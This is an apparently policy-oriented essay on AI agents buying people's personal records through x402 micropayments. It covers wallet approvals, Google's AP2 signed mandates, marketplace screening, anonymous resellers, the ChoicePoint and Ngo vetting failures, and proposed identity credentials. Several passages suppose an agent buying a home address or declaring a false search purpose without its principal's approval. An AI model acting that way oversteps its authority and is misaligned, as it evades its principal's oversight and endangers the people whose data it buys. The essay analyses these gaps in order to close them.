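This works only if each seller offers one kind of product. Merit's storefront sells email verification, company data and Minerva's consumer profiles from the same domain. If these products share a payout address, a wallet that allows payment for one allows payment for all of them. Circle's rules also apply only to requests that go through Circle. If the owner has already given someone else permission to draw on the wallet's tokens, that person can still spend them without going through Circle.

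The wallet could instead require the manager's approval. *Pay for paywalled APIs (x402)*, from the popular cryptocurrency wallet MetaMask, describes an agent that shows its user the asset, amount, network and recipient, and pays only after the user approves. The manager would see a $0.22 payment, but not that it buys someone's home address. A rule requiring approval only for payments over $1 would never apply to this purchase. The threshold should depend on the kind of record, so the wallet needs a description of the record as well as a price.

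Some default instructions encourage agents to buy before asking. Circle's payment skill, as listed on skills.sh, tells agents to make Circle's marketplace their "first move" when they think they lack a capability. An agent that can't find a sales lead's phone number might look for a seller before asking the manager. Circle could add an exception for purchases of data about named people.

### Signed mandates

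Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) lets a seller check what the principal authorised. It uses mandates, which are digitally signed statements of what an agent may buy and pay. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* describes how this works when the principal won't be present for the purchase:

1. The agent drafts an "open" mandate containing limits, such as approved sellers and a budget.
2. The manager approves it on a trusted screen that no language model controls.
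3. The agent puts together an order, and the seller signs the details.
4. The agent signs a "closed" mandate for that order with its own key.
5. The seller checks the order against the manager's limits, and the company that provides the payment credentials checks the payment. Both must use ordinary code for this, not a language model.
6. The agent gets signed receipts, which can serve as evidence in a dispute.

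AP2's *Payment Mandate* includes limits on the amount, the total budget, the payee and repeated use. Its *Checkout Mandate* adds limits on merchants and on the items in an order. None of these limits concerns the people in a record, but the item limit could restrict the kinds of data an agent buys. If a broker sold work emails and full profiles as separate items, the manager could authorise 20 work emails, and the broker would have to reject an order for a home address. But the order must match the authorised quantity exactly, and the agent can't split it across several purchases. An agent that had already found eight of the emails for free couldn't use the mandate to buy only the other 12.

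AP2 also allows new kinds of limit, as long as someone specifies a name, a data format and a method of checking. A limit for personal data could list the people the agent may look up, the permitted fields and the purpose in the principal's own words. AP2 already lets an agent reveal only the relevant entries in a list of merchants. With the same technique, a broker would see only the lead the agent was looking up, not the other 19. According to AP2, two working groups at FIDO, an industry alliance that develops sign-in standards, are continuing work on the specification. They could consider such a limit.

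The broker might be lax about checking the limit, since the limit reduces its own sales. The signed mandate and receipt would help prove that it had ignored the limit.

Card companies and payment processors have built similar systems. In March 2026 Mastercard released Verifiable Intent, which it developed with Google, as open-source software. According to a project description on Ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source code, software can enforce Verifiable Intent's limits on amounts, items and payees, while its descriptive fields only provide context. Software could therefore hold an agent to a $5 spending limit but not to a note saying "no home addresses". Stripe's Shared Payment Tokens restrict an agent to a particular seller, amount and period, but they don't restrict whose data it buys either.

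A sale that uses only x402 doesn't involve a mandate, so the $0.22 purchase would still succeed unless the seller refused payments without one.

### What marketplaces screen for

The agent may have found its seller in a marketplace. Circle calls its catalogue of more than 600 services "compliance-first", but the only compliance check it describes is whether a seller's payout wallet is subject to sanctions. Circle also removes services that stop responding. According to Circle's *How-to*, a seller applies for a listing by submitting a web address, a payout wallet and a short description, which Circle's team reviews by hand. The instructions contain no rule on personal data. The team could still reject a people-search service, but the sanctions check would not exclude a seller for offering home addresses.

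Coinbase's Agentic.Market lists services without requiring a review first. Prince and Organ explain that if a seller has enabled discovery, the marketplace adds the service automatically once Coinbase's payment system has processed a payment to it. About 70 selected services appear above the rest.

The most relevant rule comes from Agoragentic, a small marketplace. Its *Seller intake* bars the sale of email-sending services to anonymous buyers because of the risk of abuse, and directs buyers to a registered account, where identity checks apply. It doesn't list people search among the excluded services, but the same reasoning would cover it.

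A marketplace could require anyone selling records about people to name the broker that supplies the records, show proof of any registration that California's Delete Act requires, and ask each buyer to state a purpose. Circle already makes sellers publish a technical description of their inputs and outputs, so its reviewers could check that description for fields such as "date of birth" or "relatives". A seller that fails the review could still sell directly to any agent that knows its web address.

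Circle's sanctions checks show that continuous screening is practical. Companies have a strong reason to screen because US law penalises them for dealing with sanctioned people, but no comparable law penalises a marketplace for listing a careless seller of home addresses.

### Resellers and public payment records

A seller can offer a broker's data without naming the broker. SocioLogic sells skip tracing (locating people) at $0.12 a hit. Given only a property's address, its service can return the owner's name, date of birth, phone numbers, emails and mailing address. The data comes from another company that the documentation doesn't name, and the request has no field for the buyer's purpose. SocioLogic limits visitors to 60 requests a minute on its free information pages but sets no limit on paid lookups.

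The unnamed supplier probably sees all these searches as coming from one customer, so it can't cut off a stalker among the buyers without SocioLogic's help. A principal who wants to avoid a particular broker also can't tell whether SocioLogic uses it.

Opening a storefront also takes little effort. Base offers a skill that lets an agent publish a paid service and charge other agents per request. Someone with an ordinary broker account could use the skill to resell the broker's records, though the broker's contract would often forbid this.

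Investigators can get some help from public payment records. Anyone can read payments on most blockchains, and Dune, a blockchain data company, compiles x402 payments into a table listing the payer's wallet, the recipient's wallet and the amount. SocioLogic publishes its payment address, so an investigator could find the wallets that have paid it. A wallet that had paid it $1,200 would have bought about 10,000 hits. The amount can also suggest what was bought. For example, a $0.28 payment to Merit's storefront was probably for a match from People Data Labs.

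The table doesn't show whom the buyer looked up. It also covers x402 on only three blockchains, while Circle's catalogue spans more than 15, and a batch of small payments may appear as a single settlement. These public records can also expose honest buyers. For example, anyone who links a wallet to a lawyer can see when the lawyer paid a skip tracer.

### How thieves passed brokers' checks

The broker is the last party that can refuse a sale. In 2005 ChoicePoint, a large American broker, acknowledged a breach of financial records on more than 163,000 people. Thieves had obtained them by signing up as customers. According to the FTC, ChoicePoint approved applicants who lied about their credentials and gave commercial mail drops as their business addresses. Some used public fax machines to send applications for several supposedly separate companies. ChoicePoint didn't tighten its checks even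 after subpoenas alerted it to fraud going back to 2001.

In 2006 ChoicePoint agreed to pay $10 million in penalties and $5 million in compensation to settle FTC charges. The FTC alleged that ChoicePoint had violated the FCRA by supplying reports to people who had no permissible purpose, and the FTC Act by making false claims about its "rigorous credentialing process". The settlement required ChoicePoint to verify business customers' identities, visit some of their premises and audit how they used consumer reports. It also required independent security audits every two years until 2026.

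In a later case, reported by KrebsOnSecurity (2014), a single customer, Hieu Minh Ngo, lived in Vietnam but posed as a private investigator in Singapore and signed a contract with Court Ventures, a California broker. Through a deal with US Info Search, Court Ventures gave its customers access to records on more than 200 million Americans. Ngo resold this access through a website. More than 1,300 customers paid him at least $1.9 million, and they ran about 3.1 million searches over 18 months.

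Experian, one of the three main US credit bureaus, bought Court Ventures in March 2012. Ngo kept buying data for almost ten months afterwards, paying by wire from Singapore. Experian learned what he was doing only when the US Secret Service told the company. His customers averaged about 170,000 searches a month. If all of these went through his account, checking its volume could have exposed him after the initial vetting failed to.

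Accounts don't keep out every good liar, and a supporter of x402 could point out that both brokers had contracts with their customers. But an account gives the broker a search history to examine. Ngo also had to maintain a false identity for his supplier, whereas someone buying from SocioLogic needs only a funded wallet.

### Terms written for human customers

TransUnion requires anyone using a subscriber's access to its TLO search service to be a documented agent, employee or contractor aged 18 or older. "Agent" has its older legal meaning here, and an AI model can't meet the age requirement. An employee could argue that the AI is just a tool, like a browser, but this argument is weaker if the AI chose whom to search for.

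*Permissible Use*, from the identity-data broker Pipl, requires every customer to identify themselves and state their purpose. It bars anyone who refuses or lies, so a buyer who reveals only a wallet address can't comply.

Even when a broker requires users to state a purpose for each search, the answer can be automatic. Villanova Law's *Fact Finding*, a research guide, explains that Lexis, Westlaw and TLO ask users to declare whether federal privacy law permits their search. Lexis lets users set a default answer. If a lawyer sets the default to litigation and then gives an agent access, the agent could declare litigation as the purpose of searches unrelated to any case.

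EnformionGO tells customers that they may look up neighbours, people they date and the parents of their children's friends, but may not screen tenants, nannies or any "professional service provider" they are thinking of hiring. A homeowner's agent could therefore use it to look up the family next door, but might break the rules by checking the roofer Luis Ortega before hiring him.

### Identifying a buyer who has no account

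Circle says that with x402 "the payment is the authentication", but a signed payment proves only that the buyer controls a wallet with enough money in it. A broker that vets its customers also needs to know who they are and why they want the record. If it doesn't ask, it sells to anyone who can pay, but asking brings back part of the account setup that x402 removed.

People Data Labs requires its customers to have accounts, but Merit resells the company's matches to buyers without accounts, so any vetting by People Data Labs does not reach those buyers.

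Several companies are developing ways for sellers to identify agents:

- In AP2, the open mandate contains the agent's public key, so the seller can check that the agent placing the order is the one the principal authorised.
- Mastercard's system includes "Know Your Agent" registration and a credential that links a consumer's identity to a card for about a year, according to Legal Context Protocol.
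- Skyfire, a San Francisco start-up, combines spending caps with an identity layer for agents, according to VentureBeat.
- Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol has agents sign their web requests so that merchants can recognise approved ones.

These systems mainly serve ordinary shopping. A shoe shop needs to know that the customer agreed to the purchase and that the payment is good. A data broker also needs to know whether the customer is, for example, the data subject's violent former husband, who could have a valid card and a properly registered agent.

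A credential for buying personal data would need to include more. For example, a bank or professional body could check someone's identity once, then issue a signed credential containing a code for that person, their occupation and their declared purposes. The agent would send the credential with each x402 payment. The broker could use the code to count purchases across several wallets, and a court could order the issuer to reveal the person's name. If the check cost $2 and the person made 100 lookups, the check would add two cents to the cost of each lookup.

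This would restore much of what an account provides without a separate sign-up at every broker, but it has weaknesses. Someone like Ngo could rent out a genuine credential, so brokers would still have to look for unusual volumes of requests. The woman looking for her cousin has no professional body to vouch for her, and a bank can confirm her name but not her reason for searching. A survivor of domestic violence may have good reason not to identify herself to a broker when she only wants to see whether it sells her address.

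### Who could require these controls

| Control | Who could impose it | Existing power | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money cap | Principal or wallet provider | Wallet settings | Cheap records |
| Cap on people | Developer of the purchasing software | Product design | A single target, or a second wallet |
| Seller allowlist | Principal or employer | Wallet settings | The broker behind a reseller |
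| Purchase approval | Principal or wallet provider | Wallet settings | Whose record it is, unless the request includes this |
| Signed mandate | Sellers and payment networks | Contracts | Sellers that accept bare x402 payments |
| Listing rule | Marketplace operator | Listing terms | Sales outside the marketplace |
| Customer vetting | Brokers and, for some records, regulators | Contracts, the FCRA and the driving-records law | Convincing liars, and most people-search sales if the broker doesn't choose to vet |
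| Agent identity | Brokers and payment networks | Contracts | The buyer's real purpose |

Most of these controls are voluntary. The FTC could punish ChoicePoint's poor vetting under the FCRA because the company had sold consumer reports. A broker equally careless with ordinary people-search records might not violate that Act.

The FTC could instead use its general power over unfair practices. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. People can't easily avoid a sale they never hear about, so the dispute would mostly be about how much harm anonymous sales cause and how useful they are.

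The FTC has used this power against a reseller before. In *FTC v. Accusearch* (2009), a federal appeals court upheld a judgment against a website that sold people's phone records, even though outside researchers had obtained the records. A storefront that resells home addresses therefore couldn't excuse itself by saying that its data came from someone else. But the FTC would have a harder case against the storefront, because federal law already protected the phone records, whereas many home addresses come from public documents.
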